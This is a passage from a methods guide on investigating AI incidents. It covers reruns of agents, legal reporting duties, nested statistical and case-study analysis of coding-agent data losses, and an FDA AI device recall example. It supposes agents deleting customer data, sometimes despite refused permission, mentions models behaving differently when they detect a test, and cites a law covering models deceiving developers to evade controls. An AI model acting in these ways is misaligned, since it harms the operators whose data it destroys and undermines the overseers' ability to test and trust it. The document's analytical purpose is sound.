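An evaluator's conclusions add a new judgement but may not add a source. If METR and Anthropic both read the same transcript and report that a model ran a certain command, the team has only one piece of evidence that the command ran. METR adds more when it chooses which transcripts to read or learns something from staff that the company left out. METR's review also had an effect before it began, since the fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was preparing the material.

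### Rerunning the system

Unlike a historian, an investigator with the right records can sometimes restore an AI agent to the moment before an incident and rerun it with one factor changed. According to Ezell and colleagues, this may require the complete inputs, the same model version, the surrounding code and the original settings, including those that control randomness. The investigator also has to recreate the files and tools the agent was using, preferably in an isolated copy where the agent can't delete anything valuable.

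The safety team could use a rerun to answer a question that the logs left open. Based on earlier evidence, H1 (an approval step would have stopped the loss) and H3 (the agent would have destroyed the data some other way after a refusal) each had a probability of 0.49. H2 (the operator would have approved the command) had the remaining 0.02. The team could replay the log up to the destructive command, refuse permission, and let the agent continue.

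Suppose it does this 100 times and the agent still destroys the data in nine of those runs. If the reruns reproduce the original conditions, H1 rises to about 0.89 and H3 falls to about 0.09. H2 stays at 0.02, because rerunning the agent gives no evidence about what the operator would have done.

The team needs many reruns because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent destroys the data after 5% of refusals, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of including no such case. The team would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even nine failures in 100 reruns are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The team should fix the number of reruns in advance, so that nobody can stop as soon as the results look favourable.

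Reruns also become impossible when a vendor retires a model, since testing a later version would show how that version behaves instead. A rerun may leave out the cause if nobody kept part of the original context, such as a confusing message the agent read just before deleting the data.

Rerunning an incident in an isolated copy of the system changes the conditions, because a model that detects signs of a test may act differently than it would on a live system. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation when they were actually connected to the internet. A rerun in a real simulation would change one of the facts that investigators most need to understand.

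Changing several factors at once also limits what a rerun can show. After the Tempe crash, Uber simulated the event with revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that the revised system was safer, but it doesn't show which revision made the difference. Uber also ran the simulation itself. Vendors will run most such tests because they have the models, so outsiders should ask for the results of every rerun, not only a summary.

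### What companies must report about causes

New laws require some companies to investigate and report incidents, though mostly to governments. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses generally don't count. Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

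Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could preserve the system in the state needed for a rerun.

A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, under which incident reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs. The final code, published in July 2025, kept these elements. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving these models whether or not they sign.

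California's law, SB 53, uses the narrower term "critical safety incident". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, but the law does not require a root cause analysis.

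| Rules | Do they apply in December 2026? | What must companies report about causes? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, since August 2025 | Chain of events and root cause analysis, for companies that signed the code | No general duty to publish individual reports |
| EU, high-risk systems | Depends on the system; the original start date was August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying most high-risk rules | Provider must investigate and report a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | No general duty to publish individual reports |
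| California, frontier models | Yes, since January 2026 | Short description of the incident | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York, frontier models | No, from January 2027 | Uses California's definition of an incident | No general duty to publish individual reports |

These laws will help the safety team very little. Deleting a company's customer database would not normally meet California's or New York's definition. It might count as serious harm to property in the EU, but a coding agent isn't necessarily a high-risk system. The EU's duty on general-purpose models falls on the model's developer, who may never hear about a loss at a customer's company. California also exempts reports from public records requests, so the team would usually have to ask the company for its copy, and should treat it as the company's account of the incident.

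## Combining the two results and deciding whether the claim stands

The safety team now has an odds ratio from 420 recorded failures and findings from a dozen case studies. To combine them, it needs a common measure, and the most useful one is the share of the 96 losses without approval that an approval step would have prevented. If the whole gap in the database is causal, that share is about half. The five of these losses that the team drew at random give a second, much rougher estimate.

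Five cases can't give a precise share, but they can help distinguish a large one from a small one.

| Preventable losses among the five | Probability if approval would have prevented half of all 96 | Probability if it would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 59% |
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% |
| 3 or more | 50% | 1% |

These figures apply only if every case study is conclusive. In practice, the team should set two thresholds in advance for the probability of H1 (an approval step would have stopped the loss). A loss counts as preventable if the probability is above the higher threshold and as unpreventable if it is below the lower one. Any other loss, including one whose logs are missing, is undecided and counts as neither.

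The cross-case pattern holds if the odds ratio stays clearly above 1 after the team compares agents with equal access, accounts for shared products and models, and corrects for any recording bias it considers plausible.

### The four combinations

If the pattern holds and the case studies find the process, the team can conclude that the missing approval step contributed to some of the recorded losses, and probably to many. The team can't estimate the benefit precisely, because even if three of the five losses were preventable, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%. Nor can it extend the claim to unrecorded failures without tracing how incidents reached the database, because selective recording can create a gap even when every traced process is real.

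If the pattern holds but approval would not have prevented any of the five losses, something else probably produced the gap, and the case studies may show what. For example, if all five operators used to approve deletions within seconds before someone turned the prompts off, the team should ask what else those companies did differently, starting with access. The team should withdraw the claim that approval prevents losses. It could still treat the absence of approval as a warning sign, which might help an insurer set prices, provided the association doesn't just reflect how incidents were recorded.

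The opposite result is harder to interpret. Suppose the statistical analysis finds that approval makes no difference among agents with equal access, but process tracing finds that reviewers would have refused the command in three of the five losses. Both findings can be true. Approval might prevent some losses and cause others if, for example, operators who rely on the prompts stop keeping backups. The database may also understate the benefit, because its rule on near harm excludes most commands that reviewers refused. The team can say that approval would have prevented those three losses, but not that requiring it everywhere would reduce losses overall. A vendor's approval logs would be the best place to look next.

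If the pattern doesn't hold across cases and the team doesn't find the process in the case studies, it should drop the claim, as long as both results are informative. An interval of 0.9 to 7.9 would make the cross-case test inconclusive, because it includes both 1 and a very large effect. Finding that none of the five losses was preventable would rule out only preventable shares above about 45% at the usual 95% level. With these results, the team would have no support for its claim, but it would not have shown that approval is useless.

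### Where the analysis can stop

Lieberman's design has four possible endings, two when the researcher is testing a model and two when she is building one. The simplest is when the initial statistical results are robust and the case studies fit them. If a case fits badly, she has to decide whether the case is idiosyncratic or the theory is flawed. If she decides it is idiosyncratic, she can study another case or stop.

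If the researcher decides that the theory is flawed, or if the first statistical results were weak, she uses case studies to build a new model and then tests it across cases. She can end the analysis if the new model passes. If it fails, she can return to the cases or stop without a satisfactory explanation.

Lieberman advises rerunning this last test without the cases used to build the new model. The safety team would do this if its case studies had suggested adding a column for access. But it chose those cases partly by outcome, so deleting them can distort the result. Deleting the dozen cases it read changes the original odds ratio from 2.67 to 2.76. If it had instead read 20 of the 36 losses with approval and no other cases, deleting those would raise the ratio to 6.

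The team can correct for this by giving more weight to the incidents that remain. In the second example, each of the 16 unread losses with approval would count as 2.25 losses. A cleaner test would use failures that entered the database after the case studies ended.

### When "idiosyncratic" becomes an excuse

A case can lack the expected process even when the theory is right, as Hertog's simulation showed. But Hertog notes that calling a case idiosyncratic is a discretionary judgement that others can always challenge. Such a judgement is least convincing when the outcome was stronger than the model predicted, as it was in the losses without approval. A coding error is also a weaker excuse in these cases, because if the coders exaggerated the outcome, the case is usually closer to the prediction than it seemed.

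Suppose only one of the team's five losses was preventable. Someone points out that one of the four misses happened over a holiday, another involved an unusually hasty engineer, and a third was at a company with strange rules about deletion. These details may all be true, but every incident has something odd about it, and nobody has looked for oddities in the case that fitted the claim. Excluding those three misses would leave one preventable loss out of two, exactly the share the claim predicted.

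The approval claim leaves little room for such excuses because it already allows for about half of the losses to be unpreventable. Any miss should therefore be counted without looking for a special explanation.

The team's registered plan can let it set aside at most one of the five losses, and only for a reason on a written list, such as an attacker having taken over the operator's account. The person who decides shouldn't know whether the case supports the claim, and the team should report the result with and without that case.

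The plan also needs a rule for dropping the claim. For example, the team could drop it if none of the five losses was preventable. If exactly one was, the team could draw five more losses and drop the claim if no more than two of the ten were preventable. Under this rule, the team would wrongly drop the claim about 6% of the time if approval would have prevented half of the losses. If approval would have prevented only a tenth, the team would drop it about 89% of the time.

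### One calculation for both kinds of evidence

In *Mixing Methods* (2015), the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a way to combine cross-case and within-case evidence in a single calculation. They later rebuilt the method around explicit causal models in their book *Integrated Inferences* (2023).

The 2015 method sorts cases into four causal types. In the approval example, a failure is preventable if it would destroy data only without an approval step, doomed if it would destroy data with or without one, and safe if it would not destroy data either way. The fourth type would destroy data only with an approval step, perhaps because waiting for an answer interrupts a backup. The average effect of omitting the approval step is the share of preventable failures minus the share of the fourth type.

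The researcher supplies initial beliefs about how common each type is, how likely each type is to have the suspected cause, and how likely each is to leave a particular clue. She then enters the cause and outcome for every case, and the clue for the few cases she has studied closely. Bayes' rule updates all these beliefs together, including those about how informative the clue is.

A few case studies can change an estimate for the whole population because they resolve an ambiguity present in every row of the database. A loss without approval is either preventable, meaning approval would have stopped it, or doomed, meaning it would have happened anyway, and the database doesn't record which. In a simplified version for the safety team, approval would have prevented either half or a tenth of the 96 losses, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, so the initial estimate is 30%, or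 about 29 losses.

The clue is that the operator had earlier refused the same command. As before, its probability is 0.40 if the loss was preventable and 0.04 if it wasn't. If half of the losses were preventable, the chance of finding the clue in a randomly chosen loss is:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22

If only a tenth were preventable, the chance is about 0.08. Finding the clue in two of the five losses is about five times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. The probability of the first possibility therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the estimate for all 96 losses rises from 29 to 42. If the team looked properly and found the clue in none of the five, the estimate would fall to about 21.

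Humphreys and Jacobs work through a more complete example in the *Supplementary Materials* to their article. It starts with three equally likely accounts of the world, in which the average effect of the cause is 0.8, 0 or −0.2, so the initial estimate is 0.2. The researcher draws one case at random and finds both the cause and the outcome. If the clue is also present, the estimate rises only slightly, to 0.22. If the clue is missing, the estimate doubles to 0.40.

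A missing clue raises the first account's probability from 0.33 to 0.56 because the result, though fairly unlikely under that account, was even less likely under the other two. The chance of drawing a case with the cause and the outcome but no clue was 0.23 under the first account, 0.08 under the second and 0.10 under the third.

One case will usually change much less than this. *Case Selection*, a chapter of the 2023 book, gives an example comparing the types of case a researcher could study to learn how common a condition is. She would expect even the most informative type to lower the variance of her belief only from 0.25 to 0.224.

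### When case evidence helps, and when it can't

A few case studies can add a lot of information when the cross-case data have answered one question but left another open. In the online guide chapter *Mixing methods*, which shares its name with their article, Humphreys and Jacobs simulated 1,000 cases in which a cause always worked through the first of two possible paths. Using only data on the cause and outcome, they estimated the average effect at 0.99 and the share of cases using the first path at 50%. Adding details from 20 cases raised the estimated share to 98%. The safety team would be in a similar position if it knew that approval prevented losses, but not whether this was because reviewers refused dangerous commands or because agents issued fewer of them when they had to ask.

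The same chapter has a simulation in which the case evidence was useless. In 2,000 cases, the cause worked through an observable intermediate step, and nothing else distorted the relationship. But the researcher's model allowed for hidden common causes between every pair of variables. Given a case with both the cause and the outcome, the probability that the cause had produced the outcome stayed at 0.50 whether or not the step was present. When the model instead treated the cause as randomly assigned, that probability was 0.86 with the step and 0.53 without it.

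The safety team therefore can't separate the effect of approval from the effects of other differences between companies using only an unreviewed command in a log. The team also needs either a justified assumption about those differences or a clue whose meaning it can establish separately, such as an operator's record of refusals.

Simulations in *Integrated Inferences* suggest that studying cases in more depth is especially valuable when hidden common causes are a concern, and when the question is about causal paths. Adding cases and studying them more deeply both have diminishing returns, and depth often helps most when the cross-case data cover only a modest number of cases. These results favour a second dozen case studies over another thousand database rows, at least if the new case studies would bring in new sources.

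### Sampling and selection

The basic method assumes that the cases are a random sample from the population, which incident records are not. The supplement also covers studies where the researcher decides how many cases to study in each combination of cause and outcome, as the safety team did. But it assumes that the cases within each combination are chosen at random, so the skew towards losses that led to lawsuits would still bias the result.

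Another extension in the supplement gives each causal type its own probability of entering the study. For incident data, that probability must also depend on the approval setting, because in the imagined population where approval made no difference, the database recorded 60% of losses without approval and 22.5% of those with it.

Adding such probabilities to the model is easy, but the team can't estimate them from the 420 rows alone, since a real effect and selective recording can produce the same table. How probable the model makes each explanation would depend on the team's initial beliefs about recording. Only outside evidence could help tell the two apart, such as an insurer's claims or traces of how each loss became public.

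### Keeping the two steps separate

Behrens and Rohlfing (2025) propose a different Bayesian design in *The Integration of Bayesian Regression Analysis and Bayesian Process Tracing in Mixed-Methods Research*, and illustrate it with a study of colonial development. The researcher first runs a regression and uses its range of probable effect sizes and its Bayes factor to update her confidence in the mechanisms that might connect the cause to the outcome. She then chooses cases by posterior predictive sampling and traces the mechanisms within them.

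Posterior predictive sampling uses the fitted model to simulate many outcomes for each case, allowing for uncertainty in the model's estimates. The researcher can then see how typical the real outcome is among the simulated ones. This method, like the choice of on-the-line cases, works poorly when the outcome is yes or no.

*Case Selection* instead recommends working out what the researcher would learn from each possible finding in each type of case, then choosing the type with the greatest expected learning. No type is always best. In one example, a clue is decisive in a case with both the cause and the outcome but useless in a case with neither, and a different set of assumptions reverses this.

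A team that passes regression results to its case studies also risks counting the regression twice. If it starts a case study at even odds on H1 because of the odds ratio, its final odds partly reflect the regression and so can't confirm it. The team should report only the likelihood ratio, which measures what the case evidence contributed.

### Objections to mixed designs

Amel Ahmed and Rudra Sil argue in *When Multi-Method Research Subverts Methodological Pluralism* that findings from different methods can complement each other without confirming each other. One method can confirm another's finding only if both address the same claim at the same level of generality. Their example is Lieberman's own book *Race and Regionalism*, on taxation in Brazil and South Africa. In the case studies, Lieberman traces how upper-class groups' motives changed at turning points in each country's history.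 His statistics show that some measurable parts of that story have stronger effects than rival factors, but they can't confirm the claims about motives. Ahmed and Sil admire the book but don't consider it evidence that nested analysis makes a finding more valid.

The safety team can partly answer this objection because in both halves of its study it estimates the share of the same 96 losses that approval would have prevented. The objection would apply in full if the team had concluded from its case studies that companies had a "culture of haste" but had tested only approval settings in its regression.

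Even when both methods address the same claim, their agreement means little if they are likely to go wrong together. A nested design makes some shared errors more likely, because the statistics influence what the researcher looks for in the cases. Ahmed and Sil point out that a slightly wrong regression could make a variable look insignificant and so lead the researcher to leave it out of the case study too. Rohlfing warns of a related problem with wrong models. Working backwards from the outcome partly addresses both problems, but it can't correct for failures that the database never recorded.

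Ahmed and Sil's other main concern is that combining methods can weaken both. A researcher who has to master both statistics and case studies has less time for each, and may choose simpler versions of both to finish. They discuss two books they consider excellent, and in each, one method provides most of the support for the argument. Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from Above* presents more than two dozen statistical tables, but none of its six country studies is much longer than a dozen pages. Yoshiko Herrera's *Imagined Economies* relies mainly on close analysis of local reports and leaders' statements in two Russian regions, and uses statistics mostly to show that rival explanations are weak.

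Ahmed and Sil propose that specialists work together. This suits incident research, because one person can fit the regression while others read the logs without knowing the odds ratio. They also accept that mixed designs can help researchers code variables and choose cases. Better coding may be the most dependable benefit for incident databases. If two of the team's dozen case studies showed that the database had the wrong approval setting, the team would have good reason to recheck the other 408 rows.

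A final objection is that three cases give little evidence of how common a process is. Even if the researchers drew all three at random and approval would have prevented every loss, the 95% interval for the true share of losses that approval would prevent would start at about 29%. If they chose the three because the evidence was good, the cases would show only that the process can happen.

Hertog adds that researchers may overlook a local condition the process depends on. For example, reviewers may have refused dangerous commands only because the product displayed each command in full. A study that missed this might recommend reviewer approval for products that show only a vague summary. Nested analysis can handle this problem if someone notices the condition, because the team can then add it to the dataset and test it across the other incidents.

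### A checklist for a finished study

1. Do the statistics and the case studies test the same claim about the same kind of incident?
2. Did the researchers choose the cases, write the tests and state what would make them drop the claim before they read the evidence?
3. How many cases did they set aside as undecided or idiosyncratic, and does the conclusion survive if the idiosyncratic ones count as misses?
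4. Does the pattern hold in incidents that played no part in suggesting the explanation?
5. How much recording bias would remove the pattern, and what evidence is there that the real bias is smaller?
6. Which case evidence comes from an origin that the database record didn't use?
7. If the study states how common the process is, did the researchers draw the cases at random, and do they give a range?

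## A nested analysis worked through on recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices suit nested analysis better than most AI systems do, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a separate database of recalls. Researchers can use the two to compare recalled devices with those that were not recalled. The example below uses these records to demonstrate the method. It covers only three devices in detail, far too few to support a finding about AI devices in general.

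A recall often means correcting a product rather than withdrawing it from the market. The term covers any removal or correction of a marketed product that FDA considers in violation of the law (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily.

### The recall study

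*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the AI devices on FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Nearly all had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on patients.

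Of the 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) were recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Lee and colleagues used FDA's public summaries to classify each device's clinical validation as none, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. After adjustment for type of company, period of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6).

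The study's title refers to early recalls because 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. But Lee and colleagues estimate that companies recalled only 3.4% of devices, or about 32, in their first year, so many of the 79 recalls were repeats. AI devices are also mostly new. FDA authorised more than 80% of them in the five years before July 2025, according to *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026). A device on sale for 18 months can't yet have had a late recall, so the recalls seen so far will tend to be early.

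A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a lower count of 43 recalled devices among 903 that FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. The three months between the two cut-off dates are unlikely to explain a difference of 17 recalled devices, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices in different ways.

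### The claim and its rivals

The causal claim is that clinical validation would have exposed the faults before sale. Ren and colleagues publish the counts needed for a simple table.

| Clinical study in FDA's public documents | Recalled | Not recalled | Total | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study reported | 13 | 492 | 505 | 2.6% |
| No study | 17 | 201 | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 13 | 167 | 180 | 7.2% |

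The odds ratio for recall in devices with no study, compared with devices that had one, is 3.2 (1.5 to 6.7), close to Lee and colleagues' figure. If the lack of a study caused the whole difference, a study would have prevented about 11 of the 17 recalls in the second row, or two-thirds. The case studies can test whether that share is right.

Company type is one rival explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a fault also has more chances to appear when a company sells more units, and the study counts devices, not how often they are used.

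Device type may matter even more, because physical equipment can fail in ways that software can't. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A gap could also arise if devices without a study had been on sale for longer.

Finally, companies may differ in how readily they recall devices. One company may announce a recall while another fixes the same fault in a routine update, and Lee and colleagues' study would miss the second case. Ren and colleagues matched 77 devices to a problem report or a manufacturer's safety notice, and companies had recalled only 21 of them. The other 22 recalled devices had no matching report or notice. A recall is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a device had a fault.

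### Testing the pattern across devices

Ren and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model of the time from authorisation to recall, with more than 30 candidate variables. They used it to estimate hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which devices not yet recalled are recalled. The largest was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66), for devices that combine software with hardware. For devices with no information about a clinical study, the ratio was only 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52). They still count this as an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

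For a typical device that combined software with hardware and had no reported problems, the model predicts a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. That is a ratio of about 1.3, much smaller than the apparent threefold difference.

Part of that drop may come from the model. Its prior pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices but could hide a moderate effect. The model also adjusts for reported problems. If missing validation leaves a fault undetected, and the fault leads first to problem reports and then to a recall, adjusting for those reports removes some of the claimed effect.

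If recall depended only on whether a device included hardware, a rough calculation suggests that about 57% of the devices with no study would need to include it to produce the raw gap, compared with 5% of those with a study. That difference is large but conceivable, since a company adding an AI feature to a scanner may see little need for a clinical study. The published tables don't show how many devices in each group included hardware, but someone could check using the public repository that Ren and colleagues cite for the device data.

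The rows aren't independent either. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list that defines the population, has a row for each authorisation, and one product can have many rows. Philips's EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems appear five times between April and July 2025. If this repetition produced a design effect of 2, Lee and colleagues' interval for missing validation would widen from 1.6–4.7 to about 1.3–6.0. It would include 1 if the design effect were above about 3.7.

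Repeated recalls also distort some of the percentages. Lee and colleagues report that 77.7% of recalled devices from established public companies lacked clinical validation. However, no whole number of devices out of a total of 60 or fewer gives a percentage that rounds to 77.7%, and the axis of the corresponding chart in their article shows the number of recalls. The figure is therefore probably a percentage of recalls, not devices, and a few products with many recalls could dominate it.

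FDA warns that its public summaries omit most of the information that companies may submit, so a device coded as having no reported validation study may have had one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset Ren and colleagues used, found a reported clinical study for half of the devices and, for another quarter, an explicit statement that there was none. It is better to keep "no study" separate from "no information", as Ren and colleagues do.

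The studies also don't replicate each other in the usual sense, because they draw on the same FDA list and many of the same recalls. Grasel and colleagues took their recall records directly from Lee and colleagues. Their classifier scored 0.96 at distinguishing recalled from unrecalled devices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the records for the two groups came from datasets with different structures, and a language model filled in missing values mainly for the recalled devices, so the classifier may have partly learned which dataset each record came from.

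The result isn't robust by Lieberman's standard, because the estimate shrinks when the model includes rival causes. Researchers should therefore use the case studies to look for missing variables as well as the expected process.

### Three devices

A full study would draw devices at random from each cell. The three here are a convenience sample, chosen because they differ on the outcome and on the main rival explanations.

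- **Caption Health's automated ejection fraction software** was standalone software from a private company. The company recalled it in 2021.
- **iRhythm's Zio AT** combines a wearable heart monitor with analysis software, and iRhythm is publicly traded. The company began a recall in 2022.
- **HeartFlow's coronary analysis** is standalone software with a prospective trial behind it. It has no recall on record, and the company was private until August 2025.

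The sample includes none of the 201 devices in Ren and colleagues' data that had neither a study nor a recall. Lee and colleagues' article doesn't name individual devices, so a full study would also have to check whether each sampled device is in the dataset and how the coders classified its validation.

For the claim to hold in a recalled device, four things must be true:

1. The fault was already present when FDA authorised the device.
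2. No earlier clinical study had tested the faulty function.
3. A study of ordinary size would have run into the fault. One that affected 1 patient in 100 would escape a 100-patient study 37% of the time.
4. Someone would have recognised the fault, and the company would have fixed it before sale.

The first is a hoop test, since no study before sale can find a fault that a later update introduces. A company record showing that a later study of patients had found the fault would be close to a smoking gun.

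### Caption Health: the wrong video frames

Caption's software used ultrasound video to estimate the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021), the software was including unintended video frames, which could make both the estimate and the image quality score wrong. FDA lists the cause as "Software design".

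The recall covered 15 systems in five states. Caption phoned its customers on 19 May 2021 and advised them to review every estimate carefully until the company had updated their system. RegDataLab's *Caption Health* dates the clearance to July 2020, ten months before the calls, so the recall would count as early.

A clinical study could plausibly have exposed this fault, since comparing the software's estimates with those of experts on live scans would have revealed frequent errors. A study that used stored clips might have missed them if the unwanted frames entered at an earlier stage. Ordinary software testing might also have caught the fault without patients, in which case the lack of a clinical study wasn't the real problem.

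The entry doesn't settle the hoop test. It limits the recall to version 1.2.0 but doesn't show whether that was the version FDA had cleared or how Caption discovered the fault. The finding of "software design" is about as likely whether or not a clinical study would have helped, so it is almost no evidence either way. Chen and colleagues give it as the cause of 68 of the 162 AI device recalls they studied (42%), so the category is also too broad to identify a particular kind of mistake.

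If Caption had reported a clinical study before clearance, the case would count against the claim, because validation would have missed the fault. If it had reported none, the case would slightly favour the claim.

The recall's database entry can't independently confirm the dataset's coding, because Lee and colleagues took their causes from the same database. The company's stated reason and FDA's determined cause also count as one piece of evidence, not two, because Chen and colleagues explain that the analysis comes mainly from the manufacturer's own quality system and that FDA's role is to check whether the reasoning makes sense.

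### Zio AT: a fault the company knew about

Zio AT records a patient's heart rhythm and transmits possible problems for review. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the recall entry, gives two reasons for the recall. Notifications about serious rhythms did not go out until the patient's registration was complete. Each patch also stopped transmitting patient-triggered events after 100 and automatically detected events after 500. The company's remedy was to update the labelling.

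FDA inspected iRhythm in July and August 2022. FDA's warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), provides evidence beyond the recall entry because it draws on the company's internal complaints and procedures. FDA found that iRhythm had known about the registration problem since at least 2017 and had received complaints about the transmission limit since at least 2019. Those complaints revealed two deaths, as well as significant abnormal rhythms that doctors had not been told about. The letter doesn't establish that the device caused the deaths.

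A clinical study would probably not have exposed the registration problem, since researchers normally register every participant before they begin. It is less clear whether a study would have exposed the problem with the transmission limit. The company had deliberately built in this limit and expected patients to reach it only rarely. A study of patients with frequent abnormal rhythms might have shown that expectation to be wrong. But FDA had cleared the device for patients who were not in critical condition, while iRhythm also marketed it for "high-risk patients". A study limited to the cleared group might have found few problems.

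Readiness to recall explains more of this case. iRhythm began the recall for the registration problem on 1 September 2022, 20 days after the inspection ended and about five years after it learned of the problem. It had also learned of two patient deaths in October 2021, but FDA didn't receive the required reports until September and December 2022. The company did not lack information about the fault. In its responses to FDA, it argued that the transmission limit was a design limitation rather than a defect, and that Medicare billing rules required the registration details.

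The letter describes a different validation gap. In September 2019 iRhythm changed an algorithm in the device, and FDA concluded that the change had required clinical validation data and a new clearance. A dataset could therefore correctly record both missing validation and a recall for this device, even though the recall was about a different problem. Both problems may have come from weaknesses in the company's quality system, which would make quality management a possible omitted variable in the cross-case models.

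Zio AT also shows that a recall's timing can depend on which clearance it is measured from. The clearance list *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* includes entries for Zio AT or its ZEUS software in August 2018, August 2019, May 2021 and February 2023. The September 2022 recall came four years after the first of these and five months before the last. Lee and colleagues' chart of recall timing has a category for recalls that began before clearance, presumably because some recalls were matched to later clearances in this way. An analyst needs a rule for choosing the clearance before calling any recall early.

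Later documents can also be misleading. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, describes the tests behind an October 2024 clearance of the Zio AT as nonclinical. That clearance came after the recall, so it can't show what iRhythm had tested before the device first went on sale. Philpott (2024), in *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*, dates the warning letter to May 2024, but the FDA issued it in May 2023.

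### HeartFlow: no recall, but a reported malfunction

HeartFlow's software uses CT scans to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. FDA first authorised it in November 2014, after a prospective trial compared its estimates with pressure measurements taken inside patients' arteries. RegDataLab's *Heartflow* lists eight clearances and no recalls.

If the claim is right, the trial helped the company find and correct faults before sale. But a device can fail without being recalled. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) includes a 2018 malfunction report about potential false negatives, in which the software might have missed a significant narrowing. The report attributes them to image quality and uncertainty about the patient's anatomy.

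A device that misses some cases isn't necessarily defective, because no diagnostic test is perfect. Validation might even reduce recalls without exposing any faults, since a company that knows the error rate from a trial can treat an individual miss as expected performance. Without a trial, the same miss could look like evidence that the device doesn't work.

RegDataLab also lists no FDA inspections of HeartFlow. FDA inspected iRhythm just before its recall, so the contrast between the two companies may partly reflect how closely FDA had looked at each. To test the claim, a researcher would need HeartFlow's development records, which might show whether the trial had led the company to correct anything.

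### Scoring the evidence

| Device and fault | Could a clinical study have exposed it before sale? | Rival that fits best | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption: wrong video frames | Plausibly, with live scans and the same software version | Inadequate software testing | Slightly favourable if there was no earlier study |
| Zio AT: delay until registration | Probably not | Readiness to recall | Unfavourable |
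| Zio AT: transmission limit | Perhaps, in patients with frequent abnormal rhythms | Readiness to recall | Roughly neutral |
| HeartFlow: possible missed narrowings | The trial measured this kind of error, but reports of it continued | Readiness to recall, or less scrutiny | Roughly neutral |

None of these scores is strong enough to count a recall as clearly preventable. Even if a study would clearly have prevented neither recall, a random draw of two would give that result about 11% of the time if studies would have prevented two-thirds of such recalls. These two devices were not drawn at random, and at least one may belong in a different row of the table.

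The demonstration therefore leaves the causal claim undecided. It supports the narrower claim that, among AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, companies had recalled devices with no clinical study about three times as often as devices with one. Device type may explain much of the difference.

Researchers could add columns for hardware, units in use and past inspections, then draw recalled devices at random from the group with no study. For each one, they could ask the FDA for the company's correction report and ask the company for its test records. The most useful facts would be when the fault entered the product and who first noticed it.

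Lee and colleagues propose that FDA require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that lapse unless companies supply confirmatory data. Either may be justified, since doctors need to know whether a device works. But a clinical study before sale would probably not have fixed Zio AT's registration problem. iRhythm had known about the problem for years and might have fixed it by acting earlier on its own records.
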